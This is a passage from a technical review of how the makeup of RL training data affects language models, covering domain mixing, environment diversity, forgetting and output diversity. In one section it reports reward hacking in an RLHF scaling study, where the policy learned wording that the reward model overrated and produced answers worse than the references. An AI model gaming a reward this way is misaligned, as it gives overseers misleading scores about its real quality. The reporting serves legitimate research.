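*Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied the RL mixture for a model that answers questions about images. It changed each category's share of the prompts in a batch based on the difficulty of its questions, the size of its images or the length of the model's reasoning. The table shows the gain over the starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. "Locating" covers finding, counting and searching for objects.

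| Share of the batch | Charts | Science and math | Spatial | Knowledge | Locating | Average over benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| More for harder categories | 6.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| More for larger images | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| More for longer reasoning | 7.5 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| No knowledge questions | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

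Equal shares produced the best average, but it was only one point above the worst, and the comparison includes no measure of how much results would vary across repeated training runs. The most surprising result is in the last row, where leaving out the knowledge questions didn't affect the knowledge score, but the gain on charts fell by 2.2 points, even though charts presumably received a larger share of the batch. The knowledge questions require a model to recognize objects and scenes, and practice with that may help it read charts.

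Sarch and colleagues found that training on a single category did not transfer reliably to the others. Training on science and math questions made the model go back and revise its reasoning more often, while training on questions about locating objects made it do this less and search the image directly more often. A model trained on only one of these categories may use the strategy it learned even when the other strategy would work better.

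For text models, the modular gradient surgery study compared math-to-chat ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. At every ratio, the mixed models did worse in each domain than the best specialist, so changing the ratio didn't remove the tradeoff. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in supervised fine-tuning. One data selection method gave 42.5% on AIME 2024 (math) and 20.4% on LiveCodeBench (code), while another gave 28.3% and 25.2%. Math improved with examples that the study's measures rated less predictable, and code improved with more predictable ones. With the total fixed at 150,000 examples, the best average score came from 44,000 math examples, 17,000 code examples and 89,000 from other areas.

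The quality of a mixture can matter more than how many domains it covers. *Vision-G1* (Zha, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on 10,000 questions from each of eight visual domains, and compared the results with training on a mixture. The mixture did best overall, and training on medical images alone gave poor results even on medical tests. But only the mixture had been filtered to remove questions that were unhelpful, too easy or too hard.

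A second comparison in the same study shows how much the filters contributed. Zha and colleagues trained one model on 40,000 questions drawn at random from all eight domains, and another only on two existing high-quality datasets. The second model did better on five of seven benchmarks, with 76.3% against 71.5% on MathVista, for example. The first model did better only on a medical test and on questions about several images at once. Even the model trained with the full method, on filtered questions from every domain, scored 72.1% on that medical test, down from 74.5% before RL.

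### Conflict or dilution?

A model trained on several domains can do worse in one of them than a model trained on that domain alone, either because the domains require opposing weight updates or because the single-domain model gets more training on its domain. Comparing gradients helps to separate the two causes. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) measured the cosine between the gradients of six domains during training and found that nearly all pairs stayed between about −0.15 and 0.15. Math and code were the most opposed pair, and each was slightly opposed to almost every other domain. The proposed explanation is that pretraining already made Qwen3 so strong in these two domains that RL only sharpens its existing skills, in directions the other domains don't share.

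A cosine of −0.15 is a weak conflict. Suppose two domains have gradients of equal length with cosine $c$, and the model takes a small step along their average. To a first approximation, the first domain gets $(1+c)/2$ of the improvement it would get from a step on that domain alone. This is 50% with $c=0$ and 42.5% with $c=-0.15$. Most of the lost improvement comes from splitting the step between two domains, and the conflict adds only a little to the loss. That fits the results for Ring-lite, where the mixed run had at best a fixed budget to divide, and for Guru, where the mixed run got extra data and lost almost nothing.

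The approximation covers only a single step, and small effects can accumulate over a long run. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that the gradients for math and question answering were almost perpendicular throughout training, but the math score later dropped. The paper also compared the gradients one part of the network at a time and found consistent conflict in some parts and consistent agreement in others, which had canceled out in the total.

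Domain labels may also be too coarse. *FEAST* (2026) argues that domains can use overlapping skills, while prompts within one domain can teach a model very different things, so it groups prompts by what the model learns from them. For example, training on one of Li and colleagues' two math datasets, competition problems, raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, while training on the other, Countdown, lowered it by 46.

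## Is it better to add more prompts or more kinds of task?

The easiest way to enlarge an RL dataset is to collect more prompts of the kinds it already contains. Adding a new kind of task takes more work because someone has to find a way to score it. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments with rewriting rules, adding distinct instructions worked better than adding examples of each. Several RL studies also suggest that variety helps more, but adding task types usually changes other things too, and their effects are hard to separate from that of variety.

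### Five million extra prompts for RLHF

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with one million prompts on math, code, creative writing and other subjects. They added about five million more (six million in one chart's caption), mostly from open sources and on much the same subjects. After RLHF on the enlarged set, a model of about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 overall on their tests, the same as with the original million. Its scores peaked near step 3,500 and then declined.

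The original million prompts may have been enough for a run of this length. If each step used 512 prompts, for example, 3,500 steps would use about 1.8 million, so each original prompt would be used less than twice on average. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from 25 passes through a set of math problems. New prompts could then help only if the model learned something from them that it didn't learn from the old ones.

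The reward was also part of the problem. For most tasks, a reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the best of several answers sampled from the model before RL. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. But Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that the reward model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. This was more common and more severe at higher scores.

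Their remedy, Pre-PPO, uses the scores from this first run to choose prompts for a second one. It adjusts the scores within each domain, since scores are higher in some domains than in others, and keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. It then adds these to the original million and starts RL again. The idea is that low-scoring prompts are hard to learn and hard to exploit.

For a larger model of about 150 billion parameters, this selection raised the overall score on a harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on code first, then adding math and finally everything else, raised it to 35.4. The gains are small, but human graders preferred the combined method, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 for ordinary RLHF. With the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

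Low scores may not have been the right criterion in every domain. When Shen and colleagues put the discarded math and logic prompts back, overall performance improved slightly. They concluded that the harm came from creative writing and role-play, where the reward model had no known answer to compare with. Performance on tasks scored without a known answer stopped improving after about 2,100 steps, compared with about 2,800 for tasks with known answers, while performance on tasks scored by programs kept improving throughout. The experiment shows that extra prompts can't make up for a reward that the policy has learned to exploit, but not that they are useless in general.

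### More chat prompts, or prompts from elsewhere

Far smaller chat datasets gave a more favorable result. *Where and What to Reward?* used a reward model to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 chat prompts, with fifteen passes through each set. The last column shows the AlpacaEval 2 score, which is the share of open-ended requests on which a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

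| Chat prompts | Training batches | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 34.8 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 46.4 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Most of the gain in math and all of the gain in code came from the first thousand prompts, but the quality of open-ended answers was still rising at 5,000. However, the larger sets also received more training (second column), as the researchers acknowledge. The number of batches doubled from 3,000 to 5,000 prompts because the program dropped incomplete batches. AlpacaEval scores rose each time the number of batches doubled, by 11.6 and 14.8 points, so longer training alone could explain the trend. Scoring the 5,000-prompt run after its fifteenth batch would allow a fairer comparison with the smallest run.

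The same study varied the kind of prompt while keeping the number at 5,000 and the training length at 60 batches. With the same reward model, AlpacaEval scores were 34.3 after training on competition math, 47.8 after training on web questions from many subjects, and 61.2 after training on chat. MATH500 scores stayed between 78.6 and 79.2. The AlpacaEval differences are partly due to chat prompts resembling the test's requests more than math problems do. More surprisingly, training on chat raised math scores as much as training on math did.

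A model trained on many more prompts from one source did worse on open-ended answers but better on hard questions. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model, was trained on 230,000 of the web questions, while the researchers trained their own model on 5,000. Both were trained with the same verifier model, which checked their final answers. General-Reasoner scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, against 35.1 for the researchers' model. It scored higher on competition math (16.1% against 12.1%) and graduate-level science (50.0% against 38.9%). The two models also had different training recipes, so the number of prompts may not be the cause of these differences.

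### From one environment to 256

Here, an environment is a generator of tasks of one kind, together with a program that scores the answers. A sorting environment, for example, generates a list of numbers, prompts the model to sort it, and checks the answer against a sorting program. A single environment can produce as many different prompts as training needs, so environments are useful for separating the effect of adding kinds of task from the effect of adding prompts.

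Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 environments by hand and set 50 aside for testing. From the rest they built four nested training sets:

- one environment, the multiplication of whole numbers;
- four, adding division, sorting and a number game;
- 16, adding problems such as finding shortest paths and filling a grid in a spiral;
- 256, adding a wide range of puzzles, algorithms and mathematical operations.

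They trained four models on each training set with the same settings. One was a base model with 7 billion parameters. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned long reasoning, two of them through RL. They tested the models on 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out environment. All four models were more accurate with each larger training set.

A shortage of prompts or hard problems can't explain the result. Each environment has an adjustable difficulty level, such as the length of the list to sort. Training starts at the lowest level and adds the next one whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level in use. Once more than four levels are in use, the easiest is dropped. In separate runs on one environment with difficulty capped at a fairly low level, the model eventually mastered every problem, which left GRPO with no training signal.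 Without adjustable difficulty, a single environment might have looked worse only because the model had already mastered it.

But with adjustable difficulty, a narrow run has far more opportunity than a broad one to advance to very hard problems. Each step in these runs used 128 problems, so after 400 steps a run on multiplication alone has trained on 51,200 multiplication problems, while a run on 256 environments has trained on an average of 200 problems from each. The test problems all came from the five lowest levels, so their difficulty was probably closer to that of the broad run's training problems.

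The broad set also contains close relatives of some test environments. One held-out environment is a version of Countdown, and another asks for a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The set of 256 includes another version of Countdown and at least five other spanning-tree problems, while the set of 16 includes neither type. The test environments are "unseen" only in the sense that those exact environments were absent from training, so they may not require a new kind of reasoning.

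Results on ordinary benchmarks partly answer this concern. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic and instruction following. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks of math, code and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old problems raised it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. In another comparison, which started from a model with no prior RL for reasoning, training on the environments gave a gain about two points larger than training on 103,000 difficult math problems for the same number of steps. Few of the environments resemble benchmark questions, so some of what the models learned must carry over. However, both comparisons also changed the difficulty schedule, and the first compared new problems with ones the model had already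 practiced extensively.

Zeng and colleagues relate their result to an earlier finding from Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2020 as a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on too few levels did poorly on new levels of the same game. The parallel is loose, because new levels of one game correspond to new problems from one environment. Procgen therefore supports adding prompts of the same kind when there are too few of them. The environments in *RLVE* already had an unlimited supply of problems.

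### Four kinds of programming problem

A study of programming held the number of problems fixed and spread them over more kinds of task. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, used a large language model to write problems for four environments:

| Environment | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
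| Induction | A description and sample inputs with their outputs | The program |
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that gives this output |
| Fuzzing | A program and a test of its behavior | An input that makes the test fail |

One version of Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each environment. The mixed set gave clearly better results on math benchmarks. Only a quarter of the mixed set involved writing programs, yet on LiveCodeBench the model trained on it was only slightly behind with one attempt per problem and was ahead with ten.

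Adding more problems of the same kind helped much less than adding a different kind. Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 81,000, using three runs of each, and performance leveled off early with both. They then added 20,000 synthetic induction problems to the 25,000 real ones, without training for longer. The combined 45,000 problems led to better results than the 81,000 real ones on most of the LiveCodeBench measures. The synthetic problems were still programming puzzles, but they had a different layout and a different format for inputs and outputs.

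Difficulty could explain part of the mixed set's advantage here too. Most of the synthetic induction problems were easy, and the model trained on them improved on LiveCodeBench's easy problems but got worse on the medium ones. The mixed set did not have this effect. If deduction, abduction and fuzzing problems were harder for the model, then replacing three-quarters of the induction problems changed both the difficulty and the kind of task. In another experiment, training only on medium problems gave better results on medium and hard tests than training only on easy ones, so difficulty can matter even when no new environments are added. The gain in math could also come from working out programs' outputs by hand, a form of step-by-step calculation that resembles math more than writing programs does.

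### Thousands of environments for software agents

Software agents have the most to gain from variety, because every service they use has different tools and records. For *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automatically built 1,978 environments, each with a database collected from the web and tools for reading and changing it, where a typical task takes more than twenty turns. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or all 1,978 environments, then averaged the results over four types of test: database work, web search, conversations that require several tool calls, and customer service for an airline.

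The average rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest increases came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and adding more helped less. Half of the total rise came from web search, which went from 7.0% to 47.0%.

The starting point makes the effect of RL look larger than it probably was. The untrained Qwen3-8B also averages 18.4% across the four tests, so "no environments" appears to mean no training. The full method first fine-tunes the model on 40,000 sample interactions from a stronger model, then runs RL on about 5,000 tasks. Some of the 20-point rise probably comes from the fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues don't specify in this comparison whether the runs with fewer environments had as many tasks and training steps as the others. If each environment contributed a fixed number of tasks, the experiment increased the number of tasks along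 with their variety.

Another of their experiments added tasks without relying on new environments. After training, a diagnostic program identified environments where the agent often failed, expanded their databases and generated new tasks aimed at those failures. Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on database work from 29.5% to 38.1% and its score on a general tool-use benchmark from 52.4% to 55.8%. They did not compare this with an equal amount of training on untargeted tasks, so it is unclear how much the targeting contributed. Even so, adding tasks in familiar environments can be worthwhile when the agent is still failing there.

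In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with only 85 environments and 2,575 sample interactions and RL tasks. They report better performance than earlier methods that often used about five times as many environments. Their requests imitate real users, who leave out details and expect the agent to work them out, whereas many synthetic tasks spell out every step. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the result to any one difference, but the comparison is a reason not to judge a training set by its number of environments.

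### When one environment harms another

Which environments a model is trained on can matter more than how many. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of five environments at a time and tested it on all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online store; SearchQA, which requires looking up answers with a search engine; TextCraft, which is about making items in Minecraft; AlfWorld, which involves household tasks; and BabyAI, a grid world like the one Aissi and colleagues used. The table gives average scores out of 100.

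| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| AlfWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

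Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer between difficulty levels within an environment was much stronger. After training only on WebShop's easier tasks, the model's score on the harder WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. More prompts from an environment are therefore useful for an agent that will work there, even if the prompts are easier than the tasks it will face.

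When a model was trained in one environment and tested in another, the largest gain and the largest loss were both 18 points, and both were on WebShop. The gain came from training on SearchQA, apparently because it taught the model to write short search queries and pick out the relevant facts. The loss came from training on BabyAI, which cut the score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on this list and could not choose valid actions without it. This resembles overfitting to a template, since the list appeared in every training prompt.

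This explanation is incomplete, however, because a 3-billion-parameter model given the same training on BabyAI improved its WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. Either the smaller model did not learn to depend on the list, or the result varies a lot between runs.

Adding BabyAI as a second training environment also lowered performance in an unseen third one. The 7B model scored 38.30 on WebShop after training on TextCraft, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score about 16 points higher than training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues also trained on all five environments together, which gave good results in each but left no unseen environment to test.

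### Broader skill or closer matches?

Training on more environments could improve performance on unseen ones in two ways. It could strengthen skills that every task uses, such as checking one's work, or simply raise the chance that training includes something similar to the test.

To see what the second possibility would look like on its own, suppose that each test environment has close relatives among 1% of the environments a developer might build, and that only relatives help. A random collection of $n$ environments then includes at least one relative with probability $1-0.99^n$, which is 10% for 10 environments, 63% for 100, 99% for 500 and practically 100% for 1,978. Performance would rise fastest between 10 and 500 environments and then level off, much as it did for Dong and colleagues.

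The earlier toy model of templates, in which the logit on unseen prompts comes entirely from a shared weight, predicts that gains level off sooner. With ten kinds of prompt, an unseen kind already gets 91% of the logit that training produces, so going from 10 to 100 would add little. The results for agents fit the first calculation better, but this is weak evidence, since the 1% is arbitrary and the number of tasks may have grown along with the number of environments. The benchmark gains in *RLVE* suggest shared skills, because most of its environments do not obviously resemble any of the benchmarks.

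An experiment could separate the effect of the number of training environments from the effect of their similarity to the test environments. It would replace the training environments most similar to each test environment with an equal number of unrelated ones. If test accuracy fell sharply, developers would do better to build a few environments close to the expected use than to collect hundreds of unrelated puzzles.

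## Does training on narrow prompts erase abilities the model already had?

Training on narrow prompts can erase abilities the model already had, and supervised fine-tuning does this far more readily than RL. Mixing in some general data usually prevents most of the loss. Sometimes the ability is still in the network, and a little more training restores it. Earlier sections described models that got worse at following instructions after RL on math, or worse in one agent environment after training in another. This section covers everything the model could do before fine-tuning.

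### Measuring what a model has lost

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, train a model on one target task $T$ and test it on $M$ others, $T'_1,\dots,T'_M$. If $A(\pi,T)$ is the accuracy of policy $\pi$ on task $T$, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the model before and after training, then

$$\text{gain}=A(\pi,T)-A(\pi_0,T),\qquad \text{drop}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[A(\pi_0,T'_j)-A(\pi,T'_j)\big].$$

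An average score across tasks can hide a serious loss on one of them. If one of five tasks falls by 25 points and the other four rise by 5 each, the average falls by only one point. A small drop is also weak evidence that a model keeps its abilities if the model gained little on the task it was trained for, because a model that has barely trained has had little chance to forget.

### The alignment tax

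The problem became well known through RLHF. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that RLHF had lowered scores on several public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. The KL penalty in RLHF, which covers only the training prompts, did not prevent it. OpenAI's remedy was to add ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

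$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

The new term rewards the model for still predicting text from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pre}}$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. This greatly reduced the losses. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent RL recipes for reasoning, by contrast, often weaken or remove even the KL penalty.

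### Why RL stays closer to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on math, chemistry questions and tool use. SFT and GRPO used the same prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty. For math and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best results at each level of accuracy on the new task. As GRPO improved accuracy on the new task, scores on six general benchmarks barely changed. When SFT reached similar accuracy, those scores fell much more, and the loss was steepest in math.

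They could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task's prompts. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve fitted to the results had an $R^2$ of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Shenfeld and colleagues got a clearer result in a synthetic test. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any label of the right parity as correct. All five even digits were right answers for a picture of a 4, so many different policies were perfect. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One SFT version always taught the label 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, while RL rewarded any label of the right parity. RL caused less forgetting, but the results of both methods fell on one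 curve when plotted against KL divergence ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well ($R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58).

The researchers also found the fully correct set of labels that was closest to the original network's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

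RL tends to find such nearby answers because it can only reinforce what the model already produces. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 30%, 10% and 10%, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Dropping the wrong answers and keeping the proportions gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. SFT on a dataset that always uses the second answer pushes the model toward giving that answer 100% of the time, a divergence of $\ln 10\approx2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest policy that is always correct, under conditions that real networks meet only roughly. The proof uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one they use to predict forgetting, but in the digit test the proof's direction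 predicted forgetting almost as well ($R^2=0.93$).

RL also differs from SFT in penalizing wrong answers, so the researchers tested whether this penalty was what prevented forgetting. A model trained by sampling its own answers and reinforcing only the correct ones forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained with a penalty on wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

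### Does KL divergence explain forgetting?

Chen and colleagues confirmed the advantage of RL on larger models and other tasks. Their SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives gain and drop in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Training task | SFT: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
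| | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Forgetting was more weakly related to KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52 across 18 runs with two smaller models. GRPO, an RL method, always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, so much of the correlation reflects the difference between RL and SFT. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled before training. In four of six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had less forgetting.

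Divergences from different tasks are also hard to compare. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in the smaller Llama model without lowering its performance on other tasks. SFT on instructions produced a smaller divergence in the same model, 61.1, but lowered its performance on other tasks by 26.2 points. Even if KL divergence ranks training methods correctly on one set of prompts, a developer may not be able to use it to judge whether a narrow set or a broad one does more harm.

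A small Qwen model lost 14 points to forgetting after SFT on its own general-knowledge answers. The argument from nearby solutions does not easily explain this loss, since those answers should be close to the original policy. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, there was little or no forgetting. Reusing the same answers may keep pushing the model toward particular wordings after it has learned the task.

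In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) behind a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to chemistry questions. About 68% of these heads were still among those behind its answers after RL, compared with 52% after SFT. The RL model forgot less even though its KL divergence was larger. The study does not directly test *RL's Razor*, because it measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and its RL run started from the SFT model.

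*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured divergence on the training data. Greater divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less forgetting on another, though each correlation was based on only six models.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason for the exceptions. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

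$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the *old* task's prompts. Divergence on the new prompts can stand in for it only if the two sets of prompts are similar. The guarantee is also very demanding. With right-or-wrong rewards and 1,000-token answers, ruling out a loss of more than 10 points requires a divergence of at most 0.00002 per token.

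Luo and colleagues used RL to train vision-language models on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence, and this caused substantial forgetting. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty made the models learn less but did not prevent the forgetting. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies understated the problem because they used old benchmarks that the models may have seen in pretraining.

These studies compare training methods on narrow tasks, and none of them varies the diversity of the prompts. They show that RL on a narrow task can leave a model's existing abilities nearly intact, but not whether broader prompts would preserve those abilities better.

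### Adding general data to the mix

Phan and colleagues varied the prompts by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL either on visual reasoning problems alone or on a mix of those problems and general data on locating objects and reading text in images.

| Training | Outlining objects (LISA) | Math with images (MathVerse) | Reading text (OCRBench v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 26.29 | 39.49 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 40.74 | 38.55 |
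| Equal mix | 65.18 | 36.07 | 38.06 |
| Equal mix, with KL penalty | 65.08 | 33.98 | 39.56 |
| Mix with changing weights | 67.24 | 40.83 | 39.72 |

General data prevented the 7.6-point loss in outlining objects, but in the equal mix it reduced the gain in math by 4.7 points, probably through dilution. The last row shows Phan and colleagues' own method, which avoided this tradeoff. It shifts weight during training toward objectives that are still improving or unstable.

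The forgetting was also narrower than it appears from the first column. Training on reasoning alone raised scores on seven of the study's nine benchmarks, and the only other loss was less than a point, in reading text. The equal mix included training in reading text but did not prevent that loss.

For text models, results are less consistent when comparing training on one domain with training on several. The single-domain runs in *To Mix or To Merge* did almost no harm to performance in other domains, but the modular gradient surgery study trained on math and chat in sequence and found that RL on the second domain typically lowered performance on the first. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, cites the risk of such losses as the reason for mixing domains throughout RL.

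In supervised training, mixing in a small amount of general data, known as replay, can greatly reduce forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that making pretraining text 1% of the mix reduced forgetting significantly. Developers often don't have the original pretraining data, but similar text can work instead. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined such text with a light KL penalty and cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, while the models learned the new task as well as before. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay also lets developers use a high learning rate without the forgetting it would otherwise cause.

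Replaying 1% old data works better than one theory predicts. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats the model as a mixture of old and new behavior, and shows that the best fit to SFT data weights the old behavior by its share of that data. With 1% replay, the model would keep the old behavior only 1% of the time. Real models probably do better because old and new prompts look different, so a model can keep the old behavior on old prompts while learning the new behavior on new ones.

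### Repeated answers and hidden damage

Some of the harm from a narrow dataset appears only when training continues on something else. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with supervision, on its own correct solutions to math problems. The training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original ones unchanged. All three versions in the table trained on 4,480 examples, counting repeats. Each then continued with one of three kinds of unrelated training. The short runs used a learning rate three times as high.

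| Math training | Accuracy afterwards | After an epoch of everyday instructions | After a short run on instructions | After a short run on puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 problems, one solution each, about 8 passes | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 579 problems, a new solution on each pass | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| 4,480 problems, one pass | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

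Training on few problems did no harm as long as the solutions were new. Repeating the same solutions did not reduce accuracy at first but made it fragile. RL resembles the second row, where the solutions were new, because it generates fresh rollouts.

In the short run on instructions, the model trained on repeated solutions dropped between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the one-pass model, depending on the problems and the run. Starting a new adapter prevented the drop in the full epoch of instructions, but not in the harsher short run. Mixing in the original math solutions as 6.25% of the later data reduced the drop by 89% in one short run and 46% in the other.

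Five updates of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the model's accuracy in mathematics, so Sheikh describes the ability as suppressed rather than erased.

### Forgetting the training problems

A model can also forget how to solve problems from the distribution it is training on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on each test problem throughout RL. They split the net gain into the average rise to each problem's best accuracy so far and the average fall since then. For Qwen3-8B-Base on math, the rise was 28.2 points and the fall was 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7.

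The prompt set stayed the same, but the prompts that produced updates changed during training, as they do in any GRPO run, and so did the model's answers. To isolate the effect of this drift, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. With Qwen2.5-3B on math, scores fell by 7.9 points with the original order and 3.6 with shuffling. The model trained on shuffled answers also solved 59.4% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 51.9% for the original order. A varied dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the updates are equally varied at every stage of training.

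Shuffling is impossible in real RL because later answers don't exist yet, so the researchers stored successful answers and replayed some of them in training alongside new rollouts. Replay reduced the fall in seven of eight combinations of model and task. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the fall shrank to 4.5 points and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. The exception was a number puzzle on which ordinary RL stalled early, so the model had learned little that it could forget. Replay still raised accuracy on that puzzle from 31.8% to 58.6%.

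Baroian and Berger deliberately avoided replaying old answers. Shen and colleagues replayed only correct ones and gave them a small weight in a separate imitation term, which may be why the old answers helped.

### Losing the variety of answers

Fine-tuning can also take away a model's ability to give different answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalized better than SFT to new inputs but made answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. They compared training methods, so their results don't show how much the training data contributed.

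Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) examined this with 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. The Think and Instruct versions went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), then RL. The RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to RL. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

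| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

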